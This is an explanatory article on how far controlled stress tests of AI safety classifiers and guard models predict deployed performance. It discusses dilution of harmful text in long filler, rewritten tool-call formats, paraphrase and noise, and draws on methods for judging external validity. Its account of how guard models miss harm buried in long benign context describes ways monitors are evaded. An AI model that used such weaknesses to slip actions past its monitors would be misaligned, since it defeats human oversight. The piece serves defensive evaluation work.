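# When controlled stress tests of safety classifiers predict performance in deployment

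## What is a controlled stress test of a safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a program that labels an AI system's inputs, outputs, or proposed actions as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to catch harmful requests to the main model, harmful answers from it, or both. A controlled stress test measures how well a classifier handles one particular difficulty. Researchers take inputs whose correct label they know, change a single property, such as the amount of harmless text around the harmful part, and count how many of the classifier's labels change. Detection sometimes falls by half or more in these tests, but that doesn't necessarily mean it will fall as much in real use.

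Much of the recent work concerns agents, language models that act by calling tools (functions that read a file, send an email or run a command). In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier judges proposed actions in a setting called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in that mode since August 14, 2026. Anthropic explains elsewhere that most actions never reach the classifier, because the user's own rules or a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything let them through first. The deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that the classifier meets in real use, therefore depends on what other parts of the product have already filtered out.

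### What a classifier reads and returns

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to act as a safety classifier. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, for example, are trained to read text and return a short verdict in a fixed format. A guard model that checks an agent's actions usually needs more than one message. In *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the guard model receives the user's request, the session history and the agent's next tool call, and returns a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe before the call runs. The paper's general definition of the task also includes tool descriptions as input when available.

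Prompting a general-purpose model takes less work. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave two of OpenAI's open models a short instruction to decide whether a guardrail should block the user's text and to return a label. The wording of the prompt determines what counts as unsafe. Under the prompt in *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper on a guard model for agents, an agent that met a malicious instruction and ignored it counts as safe. The same session would be labeled unsafe under a prompt that counted any malicious content as unsafe. A language model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. ShieldGemma's limit is 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Full agent sessions exceeded that limit, so *AgentDoG* fed them in turn by turn.

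A probe works on numbers instead of text. As a language model processes a text it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token, and a probe is a small classifier that turns those activations into a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, start from the simplest version. If $x_j$ stands for the activations at token $j$ of a text $n$ tokens long, and $w$ for a list of learned weights, the score is

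$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

which is an average over all the tokens. The monitored model has computed the activations anyway, so probes cost very little. The best ones in the study performed about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The formula also works poorly on long prompts, because a few harmful tokens among a million harmless ones barely change an average. The simple probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of code. The short and long sets contain different attacks, so this is not yet a controlled comparison. Kramár and colleagues designed other probes to fix this weakness. They also had a probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a prompted model. A stress test of the probe alone is weak evidence of how that combination would perform.

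### Error rates and the threshold

Suppose a researcher runs a classifier on 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs, with these invented results:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The miss rate is the remainder, 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. None of these figures depends on how common harmful inputs are, but the number of false alarms per harmful input caught does.

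To turn a probe's score into a verdict, somebody has to pick a decision threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an input. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Guard models with a middle category involve the same choice, because somebody has to decide whether that category counts as unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can answer "controversial", and *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) scored it both ways. On the same 256-word texts, counting "controversial" as safe instead of unsafe reduced the share of harmful texts that one version caught from 88% to 56.5%, and its false alarm rate from 15% to 4%.

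The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary, unrelated traffic counted ten times as much as a miss. Another operator could reasonably choose quite different weights. Because both kinds of error matter, a report that recall fell by 40 points is incomplete without the false alarm rate.

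### Changing one property and keeping the label

A controlled transformation deliberately changes one property of a test input and is meant to leave the correct label unchanged. The researcher applies it to a labelled input, gives the changed version the same label, and compares the classifier's verdicts on the two versions.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) did this with unusual care in *ToolRosetta*. They took agent steps from two existing test collections, where every tool call is written in JSON, a structured format, and used a program to rewrite each call as a shell command or a line of Python. They left the user's request, the history and the label unchanged. The program then parsed each rewritten call to check that it recovered exactly the original tool and arguments. With the shell version, the false alarm rate of TS-Guard, the guard model from *ToolSafe*, rose from 7.8% to 29% on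 one collection. The rates of three of the four other specialised guards changed by even more, while those of the large commercial models hardly changed.

Because every altered input is paired with its original, a test like this can also count flips, the cases where the verdict changed in either direction. Comparing overall error rates alone can miss them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick flipped some verdicts each way, but its error rates ended close to where they began.

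Format is one of several properties a stress test can vary, and length is probably the most studied. Chen and colleagues placed short labelled texts inside Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guard configurations, unsafe recall fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless texts judged safe fell by about one point. Adding harmless text reduces the harmful passage's share of the whole, which is called dilution. Developers also run such tests. *AprielGuard* (2025), the report on a guard model of that name, describes a benchmark built from long benign documents, on the grounds that many risks do not show up in short snippets.

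Tool schemas are a special case of added text. A tool schema is a structured description of a tool's name, purpose and arguments, and an agent with many tools is given a lot of this text. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that added 20 cloud-infrastructure schemas, averaging 482 tokens each, to an agent's three basic tools. The experiment tested agents, not the classifiers that monitor them.

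A stress test can reword a text without making it longer. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of two polite refusals. A guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. Scores below 0.5 count as unsafe, so the model misclassified the second refusal, perhaps just because it contains the word "unsafe".

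A stress test can also alter the numbers that a classifier works from instead of the text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text inside a language model, and added random noise to imitate the effect of a model update. At a noise level of 0.02, the chance that the classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one dropped from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. The paper equates this noise level with turning the embedding by about one degree. But its formula for Gaussian noise suggests a turn of about 30 degrees, because a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to a vector about 0.6 times as long as the embedding. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues also caution that real updates may drift differently. Even when the strength of a transformation is precisely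 specified, it can be hard to match to anything an operator will encounter.

These tests depend on the original label still being correct after the input is changed, and some methods guarantee this better than others. A program that recovers the original tool call gives a very good guarantee. Pinneri and Louizos relied on a language model to confirm that most of their paraphrases kept the meaning. Its precision for close pairs was above 90% on a standard test of sentence similarity, so a few bad pairs probably got through. Added text can also make the original label wrong, for example if a new tool description shows that a harmless-looking call deletes customer records.

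### Why the inputs are artificial

Most of these tests use synthetic inputs, which come from a model, a template or a researcher rather than from real use. This is partly because real conversations contain personal data, and companies rarely share them. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind could use real traffic with personal details removed for some of their harmless examples, but security experts and models produced their attacks.

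Harmful examples are also scarce in real data. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, point out that unsafe agent sessions are rare and seldom public, and that finding the dangerous step in a long session takes expert labour. Toxic prompts are scarce in chat data too, though less so. Only about 7% of ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts from a public chatbot demo, is toxic, so the 5,083 prompts Artificial Analysis used for testing included roughly 360 toxic ones. A tester who writes the harmful cases can produce as many as they like and knows the label of each from the start.

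Control also requires synthetic inputs, because no log will contain the same request twice, once with short tool schemas and once with long ones. A researcher has to construct the pair. Even when the test starts from real recordings, the altered version is synthetic because no user sent it.

Researchers give up some assurance that the synthetic cases could occur. Huang and colleagues generate harmless agent plans and then insert a risk, and they note that corrupting one action can make the later actions incoherent. They train a second model to score each case for coherence, and they discard the cases that score poorly. Filtering improves individual cases, but the designer still decides how long the inputs are and how subtle the harm is, so the test doesn't show how often an operator will see each combination in real traffic.

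### An operator's question

In a hypothetical test, a classifier reads a user's request, the tool schemas and a proposed tool call, and decides whether the call may run. Researchers write 200 harmful cases. When the schemas total 500 tokens, the classifier flags 180 of the cases, a recall of 90%. The researchers then lengthen the schemas to 16,000 tokens and change nothing else. The classifier now flags 100 cases, a recall of 50%, while its false alarm rate stays at 5%.

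Suppose an operator uses the same classifier with schemas that are usually about 3,000 tokens long. Nobody tested that length, so a recall somewhere between 50% and 90% is only a guess. Her tools are also real products with real documentation, and the harmful requests she receives come from people who never saw the researchers' cases. Given these differences, she may not even be justified in assuming that her recall is below 90%, or that it was ever that high.

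Social scientists and statisticians use different terms for the doubts someone might have about a stress test. Internal validity concerns whether the change made in the test caused the change in the result. In this example, recall might have fallen because of the added length or because of something peculiar to the schemas the researchers added. Construct validity concerns whether the test measures what it is meant to measure, for instance whether schemas padded to 16,000 tokens fairly represent what engineers mean by a large tool catalogue. External validity concerns whether a result holds for inputs, systems, measures and settings other than those tested.

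The last of these matters in practice even without any transformation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in a curated set but only 54% of the malicious instructions in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, with false alarm rates of 9% and 10%. The operator needs to know whether longer schemas will hurt her classifier (sign-generalization) and, if so, by how much (effect-generalization). Evidence that answers one question may not answer the other.

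## What can a stress test establish, and what needs further evidence?

Recall fell from 90% to 50% when researchers lengthened their schemas from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The operator whose schemas are about 3,000 tokens long could draw five conclusions from that result. This table lists them from easiest to hardest to justify.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can occur. | One harmful call that the classifier catches with short schemas and repeatedly misses with long ones. | The call is actually harmless, or the miss doesn't recur. |
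| Lengthening the schemas causes it. | Pairs of inputs that differ only in their schemas, plus repeat runs on unchanged inputs. | Verdicts change just as often when the schemas stay the same. |
| Longer schemas also lower the operator's recall. | Falls in tests varied enough to cover her situation, or a test on her own system. | Her recall stays level or rises as her schemas get longer. |
| They lower it by about 40 points. | A drop of about that size on inputs like hers, at the lengths she uses. | A clearly different drop under those conditions. |
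| They cause 40 extra misses a month. | The size of her drop, plus the number of harmful calls that reach her classifier. | An audit of a month's calls that traces a clearly different number of misses to schema length. |

The test supports the claim that the failure can occur. The classifier caught 180 of the 200 cases with short schemas but only 100 with long ones, so at least 80 cases went from caught to missed, and one would have been enough to support the claim. A test with no misses would have been much weaker evidence that the failure can't occur. Even if the classifier had caught all 200 cases with long schemas, the data would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.5% at the 95% confidence level.

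The test also gives good evidence of a cause, as long as each pair differs only in its schemas. It doesn't yet separate the effect of length from the effect of anything peculiar to the added schemas. An operator needs to settle this before she considers whether the result applies to her own traffic. According to EGAP's guide for experimenters, *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, researchers need a sound estimate of an effect in the original population before they extrapolate it to another.

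The remaining claims concern the operator's system, which nobody tested. A confidence interval doesn't make up for the missing test. If all the changed verdicts went in the same direction, the 95% interval around the 40-point drop runs from about 33 to 47 points. That range accounts only for chance in which 200 cases the researchers wrote, not for different attackers, different tools or schemas of a different length.

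Even if she knew the size of the drop, she would need to know how many harmful calls reach her classifier to estimate the number of extra misses. A 40-point drop in the detection rate would add 40 misses a month if 100 harmful calls reached it, but fewer than one on average if only two did.

### What artificial experiments are good for

Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) defended artificial psychology experiments against the complaint that findings from strange tasks and unrepresentative volunteers wouldn't generalise. Mook replied that experimenters often don't intend them to. Some want to know whether a thing can happen at all, even if it rarely does. Others have a theory that implies a particular result in the laboratory, and they run the experiment to see whether it appears.

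Both purposes make sense for classifiers. If a vendor claims that its classifier's verdicts don't depend on length, one good counterexample refutes the claim, even if no customer would ever send that input. A researcher might also theorize that dilution causes the misses. A probe that averages over tokens should then get worse with any harmless filler, including filler that nobody would send. If recall holds steady under some kinds of filler, the theory is wrong or at least incomplete.

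Chow (1987) argued in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation* that realism can make evidence less useful. Suppose a freeway is wet and you want to know whether it rained or a crew washed the road. Wet streets nearby are weak evidence, because a crew could have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are stronger evidence of rain, even though they look much less like a wet road. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether length or alarming vocabulary causes the classifier's misses might learn more from 15,000 tokens of bland filler than from a real tool catalogue, which could be both long and full of alarming words.

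This defence does not apply when somebody plans to act on the result. Chow, following Mook, contrasts theory-testing experiments with agricultural ones. A researcher who tests a fertiliser wants to know whether farmers should use it, so it matters whether the soil and seed in the trial resemble those on the farms.

To choose a threshold, an operator needs to know the classifier's recall at each setting, and a demonstration that the classifier can fail doesn't provide that. Suppose 10,000 calls a day reach her classifier, ten of them harmful, and a lower threshold would add 1,000 false alarms a day. If it raised recall from 50% to 70%, she would catch two more harmful calls a day, with 500 extra false alarms for each. If it raised recall from 90% to 92%, she would catch one more every five days, with 5,000 extra false alarms for each. She might reasonably accept the first change and refuse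 the second.

### Four ways a test can differ from real use

In *Elements of External Validity* (2023), the political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman describe how an experiment's population, treatment, outcome or context can differ from those of the situation researchers care about. No experiment is valid for every target situation, so they ask researchers to name the target before judging whether a result carries over to it.

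In a classifier test, the population $P$ is the set of harmful inputs. The treatment $T$ is the transformation, here with $T=1$ for long schemas and $T=0$ for short ones. The outcome $Y$ is the error measure, say 1 if the classifier flags the input and 0 if it doesn't. The context $c$ is the system and its setting. The average effect in the test is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[Y(T=1,c)-Y(T=0,c)\right]$$

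which in the running example is 0.50 − 0.90, or −0.40. The operator wants the same quantity with every part replaced by her own version, marked with a star:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\left[Y^*(T^*=1,c^*)-Y^*(T^*=0,c^*)\right]$$

Effect-generalization means estimating the size of this second quantity, and it needs a separate assumption for each part that differs.

The operator has to assume that long schemas reduce recall on her harmful calls as much as on the test's, when comparing calls that share the traits the researchers recorded, such as the type of attack. If that holds, she can reweight the test results to match her own mix of calls. The assumption fails when an unrecorded trait affects both which cases ended up in the test and how much long schemas reduce recall on them. For example, blatant attacks are easier to write than subtle ones, so the test may contain too many of them, and they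 may also be easier to spot in a long text. Reweighting can't correct for this if nobody recorded how subtle each case was.

For the transformation, she has to assume that going from 500 to 16,000 tokens of the researchers' schemas has the same average effect as the change she cares about. This looks clearly false, because her schemas stop at about 3,000 tokens. For the error measure, she has to assume that the effect on the measured outcome equals the effect on the one she cares about. The researchers counted missed calls, but she may care about completed attacks, and an attack that takes five calls might still fail if the classifier misses one and flags the next. Egami and Hartman offer no general statistical correction for either problem once an experiment is over. They advise researchers to make the treatment and outcome as close as possible to the real ones from the start.

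The context includes the classifier's version, its prompt and any filter that runs before it. The assumption here is that the context changes the effect only through features that somebody has measured and adjusted for. Random assignment can't ensure this, so somebody who knows both systems has to argue for it.

Whether a difference between the test and deployment concerns the inputs or the context depends on what the test contained. If the researchers tested requests in English and Spanish, and the operator receives a larger share of Spanish requests, they can reweight the results to match the operator's mix. If they tested only English requests, they have no data on how longer schemas affect Spanish ones, and any estimate for the operator depends on an argument that the effect is the same in both languages.

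### Estimating only the direction

Egami and Hartman show that a weaker assumption is enough for sign-generalization, where the operator wants to know only whether longer schemas lower her classifier's recall. Researchers run several versions of the test and assume that the true effect in the target setting lies between the smallest and largest true effects among those versions. Under that assumption, if longer schemas truly lower recall in every version, they must also lower it in her deployment.

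Researchers should therefore include some versions where they expect a smaller effect than the operator's and some where they expect a larger one. Four tests that all use 16,000-token schemas might agree perfectly and still give little evidence about the effect at 3,000 tokens. Adding a test at 1,000 tokens would make the assumption easier to believe.

Results rarely agree across all versions, so Egami and Hartman adapt a procedure for showing that an effect exists in at least a given number of them. Suppose researchers lengthen four kinds of schema and calculate a p-value for each, which is the probability of a drop in recall at least as large as the one they saw if lengthening did not lower recall. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiply the $r$-th smallest by $K-r+1$ to get the p-value for the claim that recall falls in at least $r$ of $K$ versions. If the result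 is lower than the p-value for a weaker claim (a smaller $r$), they raise it to match.

With p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.20, the adjusted values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.020 and 0.20. At the usual 5% level, the researchers can claim that recall falls for at least three of the four kinds. That is decent evidence of a general problem, but weak evidence for an operator whose tools resemble the remaining kind.

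Political scientists already collect this sort of variation more often than they analyse it. Egami and Hartman found that over 80% of the experimental articles in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019 varied at least one of the four dimensions, but only 11% contained a formal analysis of external validity in the main text.

### When agreement between tests means something

If two research groups both find that longer schemas lower recall, it's natural to conclude that the finding is general. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, argue that this inference is safe only when the studies are harmonized, meaning that they make the same comparison and measure the result in the same way. They split the difference between two estimated effects, $e_1$ and $e_2$, into three parts:

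$$e_1-e_2=\underbrace{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\Delta}_{\text{settings}}+\underbrace{A}_{\text{designs}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference that would remain if both studies used the first study's design, and $A$ is the difference between the two designs within the second setting. (The paper has a minus sign before $A$, but its definition implies a plus.) Only $\Delta$ concerns external validity. Larger samples reduce the part due to chance but do not change $A$.

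Stress tests can appear to disagree because they were designed differently. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% at 500 tokens, 80% at 2,000, 84% at 4,000 and 50% at 16,000. Using the same classifier and inputs, a group that compares 500 with 16,000 tokens finds a 40-point fall, while a group that compares 2,000 with 4,000 finds a 4-point rise.

Different rules for scoring "controversial" labels can also hide a real disagreement between studies. Suppose that one guard model labels 150 of 200 harmful calls unsafe and 20 controversial when the schemas are short, and 110 unsafe and 70 controversial when they are long. Recall falls from 75% to 55% if "controversial" counts as safe, but rises from 85% to 90% if it counts as unsafe. Now suppose that a study of another guard model counted "controversial" as unsafe and found that recall fell. Researchers who counted it as safe for the first model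 would appear to agree with that study, even though the two models respond in opposite directions when scored by the study's rule.

Slough and Tyson prove that adding studies never shrinks the range of conditions in which design differences alone can reverse the sign of an effect, and may widen it. Ten stress tests that each use a different scoring rule could therefore be less informative about an effect's direction than two tests that match.

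Agreement in sign is a weak test, even between matched studies. A 40-point fall and a 1-point fall have the same sign but would lead an operator to very different decisions. The statistical version is also lenient, because it rejects agreement only when one estimate is clearly positive and the other clearly negative. Suppose one study finds a 40-point fall and another a 2-point rise, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. A test for equal sizes would easily reject, but a test for equal signs would not, because the true change in the second study could be a small fall. Failing to reject is therefore poor evidence that the direction holds generally.

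This is in some tension with Egami and Hartman's advice to vary the test on purpose. Slough and Tyson recommend varying one thing at a time: repeat the same design in new settings, then try new designs in one setting, and only then change both. This is easier with software than with voters, since a researcher can run the same pairs through a dozen classifiers and score them all by one rule. Exact matching may still be impossible in some settings, and Slough and Tyson leave to future work how close a match needs to be.

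### How often laboratory results carry over in psychology

Psychology has unusually extensive evidence on how often laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory. In 1999 Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman compared laboratory and field results on 38 topics and found a correlation of 0.73, which many later authors cited as a reason to trust new laboratory findings. In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, Mitchell (2012) repeated the analysis with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Each comparison was between the average effect under laboratory or less realistic conditions and the average effect in the field or under more realistic conditions.

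The overall correlation was 0.71 without one extreme pair and 0.64 with it. This shows that topics with larger effects in the laboratory tended to have larger effects in the field, but not that the effects were similar in size. Mitchell expressed every effect as a correlation coefficient, and the average was 0.17 in both settings. The gap between the laboratory and field effects in each pair averaged only 0.01 because positive and negative gaps cancelled out, but its standard deviation was 0.18, so a typical gap was about as large as a typical effect.

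The direction was more reliable, though far from certain. In 30 of 215 comparisons (14%), the effect had the opposite sign in the field. The rate varied widely between branches of psychology:

| | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that changed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and organisational psychology | 0.89 | 2 of 71 (3%) |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 21 of 80 (26%) |

Small laboratory effects reversed in 22.7% of comparisons, medium ones in 6.1% and large ones in 2.6%. Social psychologists study many small effects, which partly explains their worse record. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell also suggested that the records differ because workplace researchers try to recreate field conditions in the laboratory, while social psychologists often try to provoke the same feelings with quite different materials. He concluded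 that external validity has to be judged "finding by finding, setting by setting".

These figures shouldn't be read as odds for classifiers. The 14% isn't the chance that a stress test points the wrong way. A fall in recall from 90% to 50% converts to a correlation of about 0.44, which is large on Mitchell's scale, but that doesn't mean it has only a 2.6% chance of reversing in deployment. Mitchell compared averages over many studies, on topics with enough research for a meta-analysis, whereas an operator often has a single test. His subjects were also people. A deployed classifier can be exactly the same program that the researchers tested, which should help results carry over, but attackers can also study it and adapt, which should make results less likely to hold. The psychology is useful mainly as a warning that a good overall record can hide a poor one for a particular kind of finding,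 and that the size of an effect carries over less well than its direction.

### How the direction could reverse for a classifier

Extra text can make a classifier's job harder, but it can also provide information the classifier needs. Suppose an agent proposes to call a tool named "archive_record". The short schema describes it as a tool that archives a record, and the full documentation adds that archiving permanently erases the customer's data after a day. The call is equally harmful with either description because the tool does the same thing, but the classifier can learn about the erasure only from the full documentation.

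Now suppose that harmful calls come in two kinds. In obvious cases, the harm is visible in the call itself. In hidden cases, it is visible only in the full documentation. These recall figures are invented:

| | Short schemas | Full documentation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 95% | 85% | −10 points |
| Hidden cases | 20% | 70% | +50 points |

Researchers write 200 harmful cases, 180 obvious and 20 hidden. With short schemas, the classifier catches 171 of the obvious cases and 4 of the hidden ones, a recall of 87.5%. With full documentation, it catches 153 of the obvious cases and 14 of the hidden ones, a recall of 83.5%. The researchers correctly report that the longer schemas lowered recall by 4 points.

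An operator whose harmful calls are half obvious and half hidden would see the opposite effect. Her recall would be 57.5% with short schemas and 77.5% with full documentation. If she relied on the direction of the test result and cut her full documentation down to short schemas, her recall would fall by 20 points.

If $h$ is the hidden share of harmful calls, the change in recall, in percentage points, is

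$$-10(1-h)+50h=60h-10$$

so the direction reverses once more than one in six harmful calls is hidden. Nothing about the classifier, the documentation or the scoring has to differ between the two settings. The mix of inputs is enough.

The researchers could have caught this by reporting results for the two kinds of case separately, because an operator could then weight them by her own proportions. But this works only if the test contains both kinds. For example, the Wikipedia passages that Chen and colleagues added in *LongGuard* presumably contained no information about why a text was harmful, so they could hardly show a benefit from context. If researchers write only obvious cases, they will find a consistent 10-point fall however many they write, and reweighting their results won't show that the operator's recall would rise.

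## How can a test show which change caused the failure?

Recall fell by 40 points when the researchers lengthened their tool schemas, and the right fix depends on the cause. If the extra text diluted the harmful call, the operator could split the text into pieces and check each one. If the evaluation software failed to read the classifier's answers, the software needs fixing. If the software cut off the end of the input, the classifier may never have received the harmful call. All of these faults lower recall, so the drop alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

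### How far filler text lowers recall

The Wikipedia experiment by Chen and colleagues is the most thorough attempt so far to find which change causes guard models to fail. They took labelled passages from 17 public safety benchmarks. At each of eight lengths, they drew about 1,100 harmful passages and placed each one at the start, the end or one of three points in between. Each passage appeared twice, once in randomly chosen Wikipedia text and once in Wikipedia text on a related topic. They discarded any Wikipedia text that at least one of a set of guard models classified as unsafe.

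Average unsafe recall fell from 76.04% at 256 words to 25.10% at 32,768. Those averages match the 13 guard models in the main results when "controversial" counts as unsafe. The models differ enormously:

| Unsafe recall | 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
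| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64% | 17% | 22% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |

Chen and colleagues call the decline in recall monotonic, meaning it never reverses, but recall rises again at the longest lengths in three of their 15 rows. Two of the rises, of 2.8 and 0.3 points, could be chance. Nemotron Guard V2's 8-point rise is too large to be chance, given over 1,000 passages at each length. An operator therefore can't assume that recall at an untested length lies between the values measured at a shorter and a longer length.

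The reported one-point fall in the share of harmless texts judged safe looks like a sign error, because the rows in the paper's table average to a rise of 1.30 points. More importantly, the average hides opposite changes. In 11 of the 15 rows, the classifier flagged fewer harmless texts at 32,768 words than at 256. For Qwen3Guard-Stream under strict scoring, the false alarm rate fell from 21.5% to 4.8%, while recall fell from 84.6% to 18.4%. That classifier became more likely to label both harmful and harmless texts safe, and a lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall. In the other four rows, false alarms increased, and those rows also had the most unreadable answers.

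A weakness of the design is that it samples passages separately for each length, so nobody can count how many verdicts flipped as a given text grew. The samples are large enough that chance differences between them matter little, but they could still differ systematically, because a 300-word passage can't fit into a 256-word input.

### Dilution or length?

Let $h$ be the number of harmful words in an input, $L$ the total number of words, and $s=h/L$ the harmful share. Adding padding around a 100-word harmful passage to lengthen the input from 256 to 32,768 words leaves $h$ unchanged but multiplies $L$ by 128 and divides $s$ by 128. Either the greater length or the smaller harmful share could cause the misses.

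Chen and colleagues found that recall fell as the harmful passage made up less of the text. For user prompts, recall was 73.7% when the passage made up at least half the text and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. For model responses, the figures were 83.5% and 33.6%. These results don't show whether the smaller harmful share or the greater length of the text lowered recall, because the most diluted inputs are mostly the longest ones too. A 100-word passage, for example, makes up less than 0.5% of a text only when the text is longer than 20,000 words.

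As a control, the researchers repeated the harmful passage until it reached the target length instead of adding filler, so the whole text stayed harmful. Recall fell by 17.91 points, from 85.41% to 67.50%, compared with a drop of 50.94 points with filler. They concluded that dilution causes most of the failure and length causes a smaller part.

Repetition is an imperfect control because it also adds evidence. A classifier that misses the first copy of a passage may detect a later one. Even at 256 words, recall was 9 points higher with repetition than with filler. If extra copies help, they could be offsetting some of the recall lost to length.

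A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each doubling of total length, harmful words and harmful share changes recall by $b_L$, $b_h$ and $b_s$ points. Going from 256 to 32,768 words takes seven doublings, so the two experiments give

$$7(b_L-b_s)=-50.94 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 7(b_L+b_h)=-17.91$$

Two equations with three unknowns have many solutions. If extra copies of the harmful text have no effect ($b_h=0$), each doubling of length lowers performance by 2.6 points and each halving of the harmful share lowers it by 4.7. But if each doubling of the harmful text raises performance by 4.7 points, each doubling of length lowers it by 7.3 and the share has no effect. Real response curves are less regular, but the difficulty remains because nobody can change the length, the amount of harmful text or its share while holding the other two fixed.

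The control also gives no false alarm rate for repetitive text, because Chen and colleagues repeated only harmful passages. A classifier that flagged anything repeated hundreds of times would appear to work well on long inputs. Repeating harmless passages in the same way would test for this.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) avoided part of the problem by scoring sentences instead of whole texts. The researchers gave three general-purpose language models a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. With this scoring, adding harmful sentences doesn't give a model more chances to catch any particular one. Recall fell when the researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed. It rose when they kept the length fixed and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%.

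Those results make it more credible that dilution has an effect, although the models may also have adjusted how many sentences they flagged. That number roughly tracked the number of harmful sentences, even when the models picked the wrong ones. Picking harmful sentences from a list is also a different task from giving one verdict on a document.

### Evidence from inside the classifier

Measuring a model's internal workings can help identify the cause of a failure when comparing inputs can't. When a language model processes a token, it assigns weights, called attention, to all earlier tokens. These weights add up to one and determine how much information the model draws from each token. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention the last token before the verdict gave to the harmful passage in six guard models. This attention fell by a factor of between 3.0 and 5.1 from the shortest inputs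 to the longest, while input length grew 128-fold. The models therefore compensated for most of the added text.

Attention to the harmful passage rose when the passage was repeated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the passage then made up almost all of the text and there was little else to attend to.

They also measured the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next word before it answers. The margin

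$$\ell(\text{unsafe})-\ell(\text{safe})$$

is positive when the model is about to answer "unsafe". Filler reduced the average margin in all six models, while repetition left most of them steady. The measurements cover only harmful texts, however. If the margin on harmless texts fell by the same amount, a new threshold would fix the problem. If the two kinds of text ended up with similar margins, no threshold would.

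Across the 48 combinations of model and length, attention correlated with margin at 0.65 after adjustment for length, and margin correlated with recall at 0.83. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations don't prove a cause, so they also intervened in the models directly.

One intervention hid everything except the harmful passage and the standard text around the input, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Another left an equal amount of filler visible instead of the harmful passage, and recall fell to 24.0%. Shortening the visible text therefore restores detection only if the harmful passage remains.

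The starting average of 47.8% looks too high. The test used inputs of roughly 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 words, and in the main results the same six models averaged 53% at 4,096 words, 40% at 16,384 and 29% at 32,768. The 24.0% is also puzzling, because the models flagged about a quarter of inputs whose harmful passage was hidden. Some of those flags may be reactions to a harmful user request that stayed visible above a hidden response. Hiding the passage may itself have caused others.

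Hiding text can itself reduce a model's accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) hid all the filler in long reasoning problems and found large drops in accuracy, which they attributed to length alone. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) reproduced the drop on multiple-choice questions but disputed the explanation. When a small model had to look up a code number, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible had almost no effect. Liu suggests that hiding text leaves long gaps in the numbering of token positions, which did not occur in the model's training. Neither study tested safety classifiers, but any test that hides text should also include the passage on its own as an ordinary short input.

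The other intervention left the text unchanged. Chen and colleagues picked the 5% of attention heads (the components that compute attention) that focused most consistently on harmful passages, and multiplied their attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively, which was only a small part of the recall that had been lost. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall. Because length, share and wording stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that attention to the passage affects the verdict.

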